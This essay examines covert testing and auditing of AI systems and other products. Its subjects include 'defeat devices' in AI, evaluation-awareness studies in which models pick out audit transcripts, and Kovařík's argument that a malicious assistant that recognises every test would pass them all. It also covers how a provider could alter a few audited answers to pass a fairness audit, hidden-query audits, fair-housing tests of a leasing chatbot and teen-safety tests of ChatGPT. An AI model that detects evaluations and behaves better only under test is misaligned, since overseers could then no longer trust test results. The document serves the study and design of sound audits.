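American law calls software like Volkswagen's a "defeat device". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* apply the term to a device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions likely to arise in normal use. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, adapts it to AI with a definition in three parts:

- Some property of the input differs between tests and ordinary use.
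- The system behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the system nor its operator declares this.
- The system does better on the test's stated criterion under test than in use. If φ is the score on that criterion, the average of φ in tests exceeds the average of φ in use by some positive amount Δ.

Under Ferrara's definition, a chatbot has no defeat device if it refuses a request and openly explains that the request looks like a safety test, because it is declaring what it does. A chatbot that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions has no defeat device either. The definition does not require intent, so it covers behaviour that emerged during training as well as behaviour that a company programmed. This suits outside testers, who can observe outputs but not motives. However, finding a defeat device in this sense does not by itself show that anyone cheated.

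One of Ferrara's main examples is Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes on pairs of answers. It briefly ranked second, but the Maverick model that Meta released to the public was a different version. A few days later LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy had not matched its expectations, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules. The word "Experimental" makes it arguable whether Meta concealed the switch. Either way, testers can avoid the problem by getting the product the way customers do. Meta had published Llama 4 for anyone to download, so a tester could run the released version on her own computer, where Meta could neither see the test nor interfere with it. As with the rented Jetta, she could keep the test secret without lying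 to anyone.

The other case concerns advertisements rather than a model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) summarises a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a tool that lets regulators and researchers search the company's ads. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that appeared. This presumably helped some people in Japan, since the scams were real. But the regulators could no longer use the searches to judge accurately how common scam ads were, and Meta avoided both a crackdown and the cost of verifying its advertisers.

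The regulators could have used their own names and hidden only their search terms, drawing new ones at random each week and keeping them private until they had finished. Testers often overlook this option when they assume that secrecy means a false identity.

### Hiding a test from the company or from the model

The energy researcher from the first section could fail to hide her test from the supplier's staff or from the model. If she holds forty nearly identical conversations from one account, anyone at the supplier who reads the logs will notice, but the model probably won't if it sees each conversation separately. If her messages read like an exam question, the model may treat the first one as a test, even though the supplier's staff would see nothing unusual about another customer with a debt.

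A tester needs ordinary accounts and a modest number of varied queries to hide a test from the company, but she needs realistic content to hide it from the model. A false name on the registration form doesn't help hide the test from the model unless the name reaches the model. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to write more realistic tests, but rarely a reason to deceive a company.

Ferrara reports that in 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to identify tests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

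More recent models do at least as well on a similar task. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor, an AI model that invents a scenario and plays the other parts in it. They then showed the tested model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell the difference would choose the audit half the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and its Opus 4.8 did so 2% of the time. The figure was 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 14% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

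These figures probably overstate how often a model notices a test in practice, because the researchers told it to look for one. Counting only unprompted remarks about being tested gives an underestimate, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Earlier work that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite found such remarks in 17 to 21% of audits for some models.

Their first way of disguising an audit is to have a copy of the tested model criticise each message before the auditor sends it. The auditor then rewrites the message in several versions and sends the one that the copy rates most realistic. This raised the rate of wrong choices to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 7% for Opus 4.8, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For tests of programming, they also placed the model inside a real coding tool, which raised Sonnet's rate from 9% to 21% but the others' rates by no more than three percentage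 points. The models still recognised most of the audits.

The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that this recognition has distorted many findings. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often in the realistic audits, where the harm came up during routine work, than in the original audits, where the harm was explicit and the model refused. This difference could mean that the model behaves better when it knows it is being watched, or only that subtle requests are harder to refuse. Ahlqvist and colleagues themselves think that current models rarely seem to game evaluations.

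If a system did game its tests, even a long series of passes would mean little. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be safe or malicious. Suppose a malicious one wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks, at random. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be very reassuring. But a malicious assistant that recognised every test would pass them all, just as a safe one would, so after 1,000 tests the odds would still be even.

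The company can help to prevent this by giving the auditor the tools and instructions its model normally receives. The study on realistic audits has a senior author at Anthropic, whose models it tested. A declared audit may sometimes be harder for the model to recognise than a covert one, because a covert tester outside the company has to guess what real use looks like. In a covert test, a story realistic enough to fool the model may also fool a safety reviewer who reads it.

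### Two changed answers in 400

Kovařík's argument applies equally to companies. A provider that recognises an auditor's questions can change its answers to them without otherwise changing the product. Godinot and colleagues calculate how little the provider would have to change.

Suppose an auditor sends 200 applications from men and 200 from women to an AI system that approves or refuses loans. The system approves 120 of the men (60%) and 98 of the women (49%), a gap of 11 percentage points. The auditor allows a gap of at most 10. If the provider changes two of the women's refusals to approvals, the women's approval rate rises to 50% and the system passes.

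In general, one changed answer moves the approval rate of a group of size n by 1/n, so it has the largest effect in the smaller group. To pass, the provider must change at least

(true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. Here that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one change would be enough.

Auditors can try to catch this with check queries, whose correct answers they already know. If the provider changes m of n answers, and the auditor has included k check queries that look exactly like the rest, the chance that the provider changes at least one of them is

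1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

With two changes in 400 queries and 20 check queries, the chance of catching the provider is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20, or about 10%. The full formula multiplies m/n (here 2/400) by the probability that a check query stays disguised. If that probability is 80%, the chance falls to about 8%. Even if every check query stayed disguised, a 90% chance of catching the provider would take about 460 of them, more than the whole audit contains.

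The best quantitative argument for secrecy is that a declared audit with a known set of questions can miss a deliberate cheat nine times out of ten when the cheat only needs to hide a small gap. Hiding a larger gap takes more changes and is easier to catch.

### An audit with hidden queries

Godinot and colleagues propose a declared audit in which the provider cannot see which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the provider first agree on a long list of cases, say 2,000 loan applications. The provider runs its system on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, which lets the auditor detect later changes. The auditor then picks 400 cases at random and fetches only those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor sees no more of the provider's answers than in an ordinary audit,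 and the provider cannot tailor its answers to the 400.

The provider can still falsify answers across the whole list. The gap in a random sample will differ somewhat from the gap in the list, so how many answers the provider changes depends on how sure it wants to be of passing. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability 1 − δ if it brings the gap in the list below the limit by a margin of √(2 ln(4/δ)/n), where n is now the size of the smaller group in the sample. For a 95% chance of passing in the loan example, this cautious bound gives a margin of 0.21, which is more than the entire permitted gap, so the provider could at most remove the gap completely.

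The table applies their detection formula to the loan example, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the list and 20 perfectly disguised check queries. The chances of passing come from standard sampling theory.

| What the provider does | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance of getting caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the 400 queries and changes just enough | 2 of 400 | Certain | About 10% |
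| Cannot see them, and lowers the gap in the list to the limit | 10 of 2,000 | About half | About 10% |
| Cannot see them, and removes the gap in the list | 110 of 2,000 | About 98% | About 68% |

A longer list forces the provider either to gamble on which items are sampled or to change far more answers than before. That should deter a bank that could lose its licence, but perhaps not a company that expects only a small fine. A longer list does not by itself make cheating easier to catch, because 10 changes in 2,000 are the same proportion as 2 in 400.

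In simulations on three public datasets, hidden queries often roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 20 check queries on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict which defendants will reoffend, the chance of catching a provider that hid half of its racial gap rose from 37% to 60%. The method did badly where one group was very small. In a dataset of hateful posts where the smallest language group made up 8% of cases, even 50 check queries raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

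A more serious weakness is that the provider knows the whole list. It could use a fairer system to answer the listed queries than the one its customers use, much as Meta sent LMArena a different Llama. Only the check queries connect the list to the real product. Godinot and colleagues suggest two ways to get answers to them, one of which is to send them to the provider's public service. An auditor who does this without announcing it is running a small covert test inside a declared audit. The test need not involve deceiving a person, and twenty ordinary queries impose much less on the provider than a whole study under a false name.

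### When the case for deception remains

Hidden queries leave little reason for deception when a regulator can force the provider to take part, write the questions in advance and score each answer simply. Loan decisions fit this description well, as does part of the energy study. A regulator could give the supplier 2,000 opening messages from customers in debt and secretly check whether the chatbot's replies to 400 of them mention the hardship scheme.

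The method works poorly for long conversations, because each question depends on the previous answer and nobody can list all the questions beforehand. Most outsiders also cannot use it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that regulators can often see documents, logs or the system itself, whereas independent researchers and civil-society groups usually see only inputs and outputs. Access programs could narrow this difference, but until they do, an independent researcher has a better argument for secrecy than a regulator.

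Even then, she should first try to test the chatbot without inventing details. She can pay for an ordinary subscription in her own name, much as the Volkswagen testers rented a car, or ask real customers in debt to share their conversations, as the Passat's owner shared a car. An invented detail is easier to justify if the chatbot's behaviour depends on it and no real user can supply it safely. A false age may meet this standard in a test of how a chatbot treats teenagers, but a false surname on the same account may be unnecessary.

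The energy researcher could find out how much deception she needs before she uses much of it. She could ask the chatbot what help exists for a customer who has lost her job, which is an honest question, and compare the answers with those from a few conversations in which she claims to be that customer. If the answers match, she can stop pretending. She could also ask the same honest questions from a declared account and an ordinary one. If the chatbot mentions the hardship scheme only when the supplier knows who is asking, she has found the same kind of gap that the West Virginia team found between laboratory and road tests.

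## Fair-housing testers and an AI leasing assistant

For decades, civil-rights groups in the United States have sent matched pairs of testers posing as renters to the same landlord and compared the answers. The Supreme Court has allowed such testers to sue. In 2023 one of these groups sued a landlord and its software supplier over an AI leasing assistant that turned away people with housing vouchers. The case is a good argument for covert testing because a real renter had complained first and the investigation probably took little of anyone's time.

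### How a paired test works

Paired testing is "the canonical method in fair housing enforcement", according to *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations. Suppose a group suspects that a landlord turns away Black renters. A coordinator picks an advertised apartment and gives a Black tester and a white tester nearly the same income, job and family size. The Black tester's finances are often slightly better, so that the landlord cannot blame a refusal on money. The testers contact the landlord separately, ask for the same thing and, before talking to each other, write down what happened. The coordinator then compares the two records.

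A single difference in treatment proves little, because someone may have rented the apartment between the two visits. The coordinator therefore repeats the test with new pairs of testers and varies who goes first. Suppose the landlord treats the testers differently in six of ten pairs, and the white tester does better in all six. If the differences were accidental, each would be equally likely to favour either tester, and the chance of all six favouring the white tester would be (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64.

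The method depends on deception because a landlord who knew which enquiries were tests could treat the two testers alike. Landlords have as much reason as the Chicago clinics to give false answers to a questionnaire, and some people do not know how they would behave, as Gaddis and Crabtree point out in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* (2021). Records of real applicants are not much better as evidence, since any two applicants differ in many ways besides race.

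The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied the idea to job applications in "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, randomly giving half of them names common among white Americans and the other half names common among Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Names can also suggest social class, so race may not explain the whole gap.

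By the standard formula, a study would need about 1,130 false résumés in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like this at the usual 5% significance level. If a landlord refuses every voucher holder and says so, a handful of enquiries is enough. The amount of deception a tester needs therefore depends heavily on how large and how open the discrimination is.

### Havens Realty and the tester's right to sue

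The main legal authority for testers is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A housing group near Richmond, Virginia, sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask about apartments that Havens Realty owned. According to their lawsuit, Havens repeatedly told Coleman it had nothing available but told Willis it had vacancies. Neither tester wanted an apartment, but a third plaintiff, Paul Coles, did. Coles, who was Black, said Havens had turned him away too.

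The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Elsewhere the Act protects people who make a "bona fide offer" to rent, but Congress left that condition out of this provision. The Court concluded that Coleman had a right to truthful information and had suffered an injury if Havens lied to her, even if she expected the lie. Willis could not sue as a tester because Havens had told him the truth. The housing group could sue if it showed that the discrimination had drained its resources and impaired its counselling and referral work.

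The decision helps distinguish the two deceptions, though a right to sue does not morally justify lying. Havens allegedly hid a fact that Coleman had a legal right to know, while Coleman hid her reason for asking, which a landlord has a much weaker claim to know before anyone applies for a lease.

The Supreme Court made organisations' right to sue less secure in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug. It called *Havens* "an unusual case" and said that a group cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to gather information and oppose a policy. A housing group whose only loss is the cost of its own tests may now struggle in court. The ruling did not take away claims like Coleman's. In Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, Yana Rusovski, a real-estate lawyer who advises housing providers, still warns them that testers can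 sue.

### Open Communities v. Harbor Group

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman, wanted to rent an apartment in Wheeling, a suburb of Chicago. She had a Housing Choice Voucher, often called a Section 8 voucher, a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent. The AI leasing assistant on the website of the landlord, Harbor Group, told her that the company would not accept her voucher. Richardson complained to Open Communities, a fair-housing non-profit in Evanston.

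Open Communities then investigated for more than six months in several states. It reported in 2024 that it had examined the assistant's replies about vouchers at more than 100 Harbor properties. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports that over 100 automated replies turned people away.

On 25 September 2023, Open Communities and Richardson sued several Harbor companies and PERQ, the Indianapolis firm that supplied the assistant. They alleged that the defendants deliberately used it to communicate a blanket "no Section 8" policy, according to The Daily Northwestern. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) described the assistant as "preprogrammed" to detect voucher holders and then refuse them. If that is right, the refusals carried out a company policy and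 were not occasional mistakes by a language model.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, notes that federal law does not protect tenants from discrimination by source of income. The plaintiffs therefore argued that refusing vouchers had a disparate impact, meaning that a rule neutral on its face falls much more heavily on one racial group without adequate justification. Open Communities said that Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, far above their share of the population. Transcripts could not establish this part of the case, because the assistant could produce the effect without information about anyone's race.

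Open Communities does not describe in its announcements what its investigators typed or whether they used invented names. A similar investigation in Boston gives an idea of common practice. Testers for the Housing Rights Initiative, a New York non-profit, looked for advertised apartments within the voucher programme's rent limits and called or texted the numbers listed, according to *Housing watchdog files court complaint against 20 landlords, agents* (2024). The group states in its court complaint that the testers posed as voucher holders.

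Testing a leasing assistant with a blanket policy might require less pretence than that, since anyone can ask whether a building accepts vouchers without claiming to hold one. Testers need to pretend to have a voucher only if the assistant's refusal is limited to people who say they have one, which is possible given how Open Communities described it.

### What the landlord and PERQ accepted

The parties settled in January 2024 through a consent decree, an agreement submitted to a court. Harbor agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income. For two years, it would report its voucher applications and denials in eight states, including Illinois and Washington, to Open Communities, according to Evanston Now. Open Communities would also help review Harbor's policies and provide fair-housing training for its employees nationwide.

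PERQ's promise may matter more because it covers every landlord that uses its software. The firm agreed not to provide an automated leasing service whose replies violate the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants. Open Communities would work with both companies to improve the replies.

The defendants admitted no wrongdoing and said they settled only to avoid the cost of more litigation. The court never decided whether the refusals broke federal law. The financial terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much Open Communities gained from the case. It had an interest in winning, but so did Richardson and other voucher holders, and the published terms mostly benefit them.

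While Open Communities collected evidence, the assistant presumably went on turning people away. Calling Harbor in the first week might have ended the refusals sooner, but Harbor might then have fixed the assistant only in Wheeling, and PERQ's other clients would not have heard about the problem. Six months seems long for a test this simple, though the group also had to establish which companies were responsible and prepare a lawsuit. Testers who find that a product is refusing people homes should at least be able to explain each further month they wait to disclose it.

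### The objection about unpaid time

The most common complaint about paired tests is that they take people's time without their consent. Gaddis and Crabtree recount that some British members of parliament complained about this after academics sent them emails from invented constituents. Employers have a similar complaint, and theirs may be stronger, since reading a résumé usually takes longer than answering a short email.

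The economists Peter Riach and Judith Rich defended the method in "Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination: Are They Ethical?" (2004). Their reasons are close to those Matthew Salganik gives for allowing fake job applications, including the small inconvenience to employers. Researchers can reduce this by turning down offers quickly. The defence is sound if the inconvenience is small, which a rough estimate can help to check.

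Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés in their study and received roughly 392 callbacks. If employers spent one minute reading each résumé and ten more minutes on each callback, the reading took 81 hours and the callbacks 65, or about 147 hours in all. Spread over 1,300 employers, that is just under seven minutes each. The table varies these assumptions and compares the results with the staff time taken by 4,870 enquiries to leasing chatbots, assuming staff spend ten minutes on any conversation that reaches them.

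| Test | Assumption | Total staff time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Résumés, quick reading | 30 seconds each, 5 minutes per callback | 73 hours |
| Résumés, middle estimate | 1 minute each, 10 minutes per callback | 147 hours |
| Résumés, careful reading | 3 minutes each, 20 minutes per callback | 374 hours |
| Chatbot, no person involved | No handovers | None |
| Chatbot, few handovers | 2% reach a person | 16 hours |
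| Chatbot, many handovers | 18% reach a person | 146 hours |

The minutes are guesses, but even the highest estimate for résumés is only about 17 minutes per employer, which seems reasonable for good evidence of discrimination in hiring. A chatbot test takes much less staff time unless nearly a fifth of the conversations reach a person. An investigation the size of Open Communities', with one conversation at each of 100 properties and 2% of them handed to a person, would take about 20 minutes of staff time in total.

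Besides taking up staff time, fake applicants can push real ones out of the pool an employer calls back, as Gaddis and Crabtree acknowledge. If every employer in the résumé study had a fixed number of callbacks to give, up to 392 real people could have missed one. The true number is probably much lower, but missing an interview matters more than losing a minute of staff time, and the applicants who miss out often need the work.

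The burdens of testing also add up across studies. Ethics boards do not know how many other researchers are testing the same employers at the same time. Gaddis and Crabtree suggest a central system for tracking such studies. For chatbots, a shared register might also save work, since one group could use another's transcripts to answer its own question.

### What changes when software answers

Automation makes it easy to repeat a test many times. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* describes a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes. They varied race, sexuality, gender, family status and source of income, and reported racial steering, which means directing people towards different neighbourhoods according to race. At one minute per enquiry, human agents would have needed 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks, to answer the same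 questions. The researchers tested the model directly, not through a landlord's website, so they took up no leasing agent's time.

Running many tests also helps because small changes can alter the result. In a later study of seven models, Samad and colleagues found that steering varied substantially from city to city. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) reports that, for Black users in New York, the plain prompt gave a statistically significant result for Llama, while adding a description of the user's lifestyle gave one for Mistral and Claude. A tester who tried one model with one wording could easily have missed the problem or exaggerated it.

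The other big improvement is that a chat leaves an exact record of both sides, whereas testers who visit a landlord rely on notes and memory. Rusovski thinks this makes leasing chatbots an efficient target for testers, and warns that one fault can quickly create many written records. She advises landlords to regularly check the chatbot's replies to common questions. A landlord could do that in an afternoon, which weakens any complaint about being caught unprepared by covert testers.

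Software can also make it easier to say who is responsible. In Hawaii, a leasing agent for the landlord Greystar told a Housing Rights Initiative tester that a voucher had to cover the entire rent, according to News From The States' *Major landlord accused of discriminating against Section 8 renters in Hawaiʻi*. That was wrong under state law, but one phone call isn't enough to tell whether the company had trained the agent badly or the agent had made a mistake. A scripted refusal on a company's website is the company's own statement, so John Galliher's argument about accountability applies to it without exposing a junior employee. Responsibility is harder to assign with newer assistants that mix scripts with generated text, because their replies can vary with a user's phrasing.

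Testing an AI leasing assistant can still burden people in some of the same ways as testing a human agent. Leasing assistants are designed to turn enquiries into viewings, so a tester who leaves a phone number may get a call from an agent who works on commission. If she books a viewing, a real renter may lose the slot. If she applies, the landlord may hold an apartment for a fictitious applicant while a family with an expiring housing voucher goes elsewhere.

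Testers can avoid most of this by stopping once the assistant has answered the question about vouchers, but sometimes they have to go further. In 2024 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and two Pennsylvania groups filed a federal complaint against Tenant Turner, alleging that its software prevented voucher holders from scheduling viewings. The case appears in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). A tester checking for that fault has to try to book a viewing. She should choose a distant date, cancel immediately and never submit an application. If a person takes over the chat, she should end it politely unless she is testing how staff behave, which would need its own justification.

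### The law and the money in late 2026

The legal theory behind the Harbor case has lost much of its federal support. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). On 14 January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act because it wants courts to settle these questions (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). The Trump administration was still pursuing the broader rollback in September, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

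HUD cannot abolish disparate-impact claims by itself, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, as NCSHA's *HUD proposes rescission of disparate impact rule* notes. A group could still bring a case like the one against Harbor, but it would have less help from federal rules and could expect little help from federal officials.

State law offers a simpler route where it bans discrimination by source of income. Illinois has banned it since 2023, and a tester there only needs to show that a landlord refused a voucher. In January 2025 lawyers for the Housing Rights Initiative filed 176 complaints with the state after an undercover investigation, according to DRA's *Housing Rights Initiative v. 160+ Housing Providers*. A landlord is still trying to narrow the ban, and in August 2026 the state's attorney general asked an appeal court to reject the attempt,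 according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul, Department of Human Rights Urge Illinois Appellate Court* (2026).

Funding for testers has been just as uncertain. HUD has usually awarded more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000 to groups that prevent and investigate housing discrimination. In July 2026 it announced that it would put $46 million of the $56 million available into five grants, including $25 million for one law school. NFHA and other groups sued, and on 26 August a federal judge in Boston blocked the plan because HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for it, as Raymond reported in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups* (2026).

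Earlier attempts to cut the funding had forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). Private groups and the Justice Department together processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA represents many of the affected groups and has an interest in the dispute, but it is probably right that the drop does not mean there was less discrimination. Renters are less likely to file a complaint when the local office has closed. A group with a smaller budget can still afford to test a leasing chatbot, but it may not be able to pay for a lawsuit to make the landlord change the chatbot's answers.

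## Adults posing as teenagers to test ChatGPT and other chatbots

An adult has no honest way to find out how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old in crisis, because its protections for teenagers depend mainly on the age given for the account. In 2026 two campaigning groups tested those protections by having adults pose as teenagers. They had about as good a reason for deception as any covert tester could have. Their evidence is weaker than their headlines suggest, partly because one group did not know a basic fact about ChatGPT that OpenAI, its maker, could have provided.

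### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media is an American non-profit that advises families on technology. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT for weeks when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised to alert parents to dangerous conversations, let them schedule a study mode and make the chatbot act less like a friend.

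The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch of ChatGPT's teen mode and half from after it. From 13 July to 17 August, testers used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, others registered to 17-year-olds with no link. From 25 August to 28 September, they ran the same prompts in teen mode and added free accounts and other ages. They also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to pose as children who had lied about being adults. ChatGPT never asked any of them to prove their age.

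The test was only partly secret. The Youth AI Safety Institute formally asks a company for information before testing its product, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Its post about the launch, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, included a screenshot from one of the institute's teen accounts. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect a test but presumably did not know which accounts belonged to the testers. Sissela Bok accepted a similar arrangement for unmarked police cars.

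### Fewer hotlines, more advice to tell an adult

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The testers therefore could not change the standard after seeing the replies. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

| Help in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
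| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals is probably real. If nothing had changed and replies were independent, a drop of at least ten percentage points would happen by chance about one time in eighty, and a drop of at least three points, as in the "any of the above" row, about a quarter of the time. The institute's summary stresses that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but it had missed nearly as many before.

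The changes also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none needed one. Nearly every crisis reply contained a follow-up question before the launch, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards.

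The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen mode may not have caused all of the differences. Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in both periods and generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. The clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound, and some of it better than in July.

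Other promised protections worked less well. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. But a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her she didn't have to stop.

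OpenAI disputes several of these findings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that its own larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period, and that Study Hours is designed to let teenagers leave it. The first reply does not contradict the institute's result, because ChatGPT could show hotlines more often overall, for example to people who do not need them, and still show them less often to people who do. According to the institute, OpenAI has not published safety data for each feature, so outsiders cannot check. The reply about Study Hours is fair, and the institute concedes that OpenAI's help pages describe the feature accurately, but parents may not understand it that way.

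### The missing alerts and the three-hour delay

The most alarming result was that none of the test conversations produced an alert to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history, linked each one to a parent's account, and then described a crisis in explicit terms as one of four invented teenagers. One was Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

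The institute sent OpenAI a draft before publication, and OpenAI explained only then that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The institute checked its accounts and found that it had linked some for less than three hours and others for longer. OpenAI spokesperson Eric Porterfield told NPR that the researchers "didn't wait long enough" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no alerts.

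The strength of this result depends on how many accounts were ready, and neither Siegel nor the institute's editorial note gives that number. If the true alert rate is r, the chance of seeing no alerts from n ready accounts is (1 − r)^n. With 12 accounts, this chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 22%, so the test would rule out rates much higher than that. With only four, the threshold is about 53%. Seeing no alerts from 12 accounts would be damning, but if there were only four, alerts might still arrive about half the time, which is poor for a safety feature.

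The institute could have avoided this by asking how soon alerts start working, which any parent might ask and which wouldn't reveal which accounts belong to testers. The institute says it requests information before every test, so either it didn't ask this question or it didn't get an answer. Once it learned of the delay, it could also have linked a dozen new accounts, waited overnight and repeated the conversations, which might have taken two or three days. Instead it published the original result with a note that it stood by its interpretation.

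But OpenAI's explanation does not reflect well on the company either. Parents, like the testers, did not know about the delay, and OpenAI added it to its help page only after receiving the institute's draft. A mother who links the accounts because she is worried about her son tonight gets no alerts for the first three hours. The test did the public some good by revealing the delay, even though the delay also weakened the test.

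The accounts that the institute used for weeks offer better evidence. Before the launch, the institute sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. The psychiatrists judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, the institute sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. The parent again received two alerts, but within an hour of testing on those topics. Alerts seem to have become faster but remained rare.

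The institute concludes from this that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The older accounts had also been linked for longer and had given OpenAI's system hundreds more chances to react, and the test cannot separate these explanations.

The accounts registered to 19-year-olds have a similar problem. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the testers may have stopped halfway. It also said that users get some extra protections in the meantime, though these are weaker than in teen mode. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't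 safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, answers on the institute's behalf that seven days is already a long time for a child to use the adult version. This is a good argument for faster age checks, but it does not show that the age prediction fails.

### Two tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate), which campaigns against harmful content online, published a smaller study, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), researchers opened four ChatGPT accounts with birth dates that made the users 13, one each in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and classed 41% of the replies as harmful. When the first reply was safe, they disguised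 the request, for example as homework or fiction, and tried again. This raised the harmful share to 82%.

The researchers linked each of the four teenage accounts to an adult's account in the same country. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent received one, and the other two parents received none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, although the researchers had also asked about eating disorders and drugs. Four accounts are too few to compare countries, but the result fits the institute's finding that alerts are rare.

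The Center and the broadcaster CNN had published a test of ten popular chatbots in March 2026. Researchers used accounts for two invented 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and tested the chatbots with 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship. They collected 720 replies.

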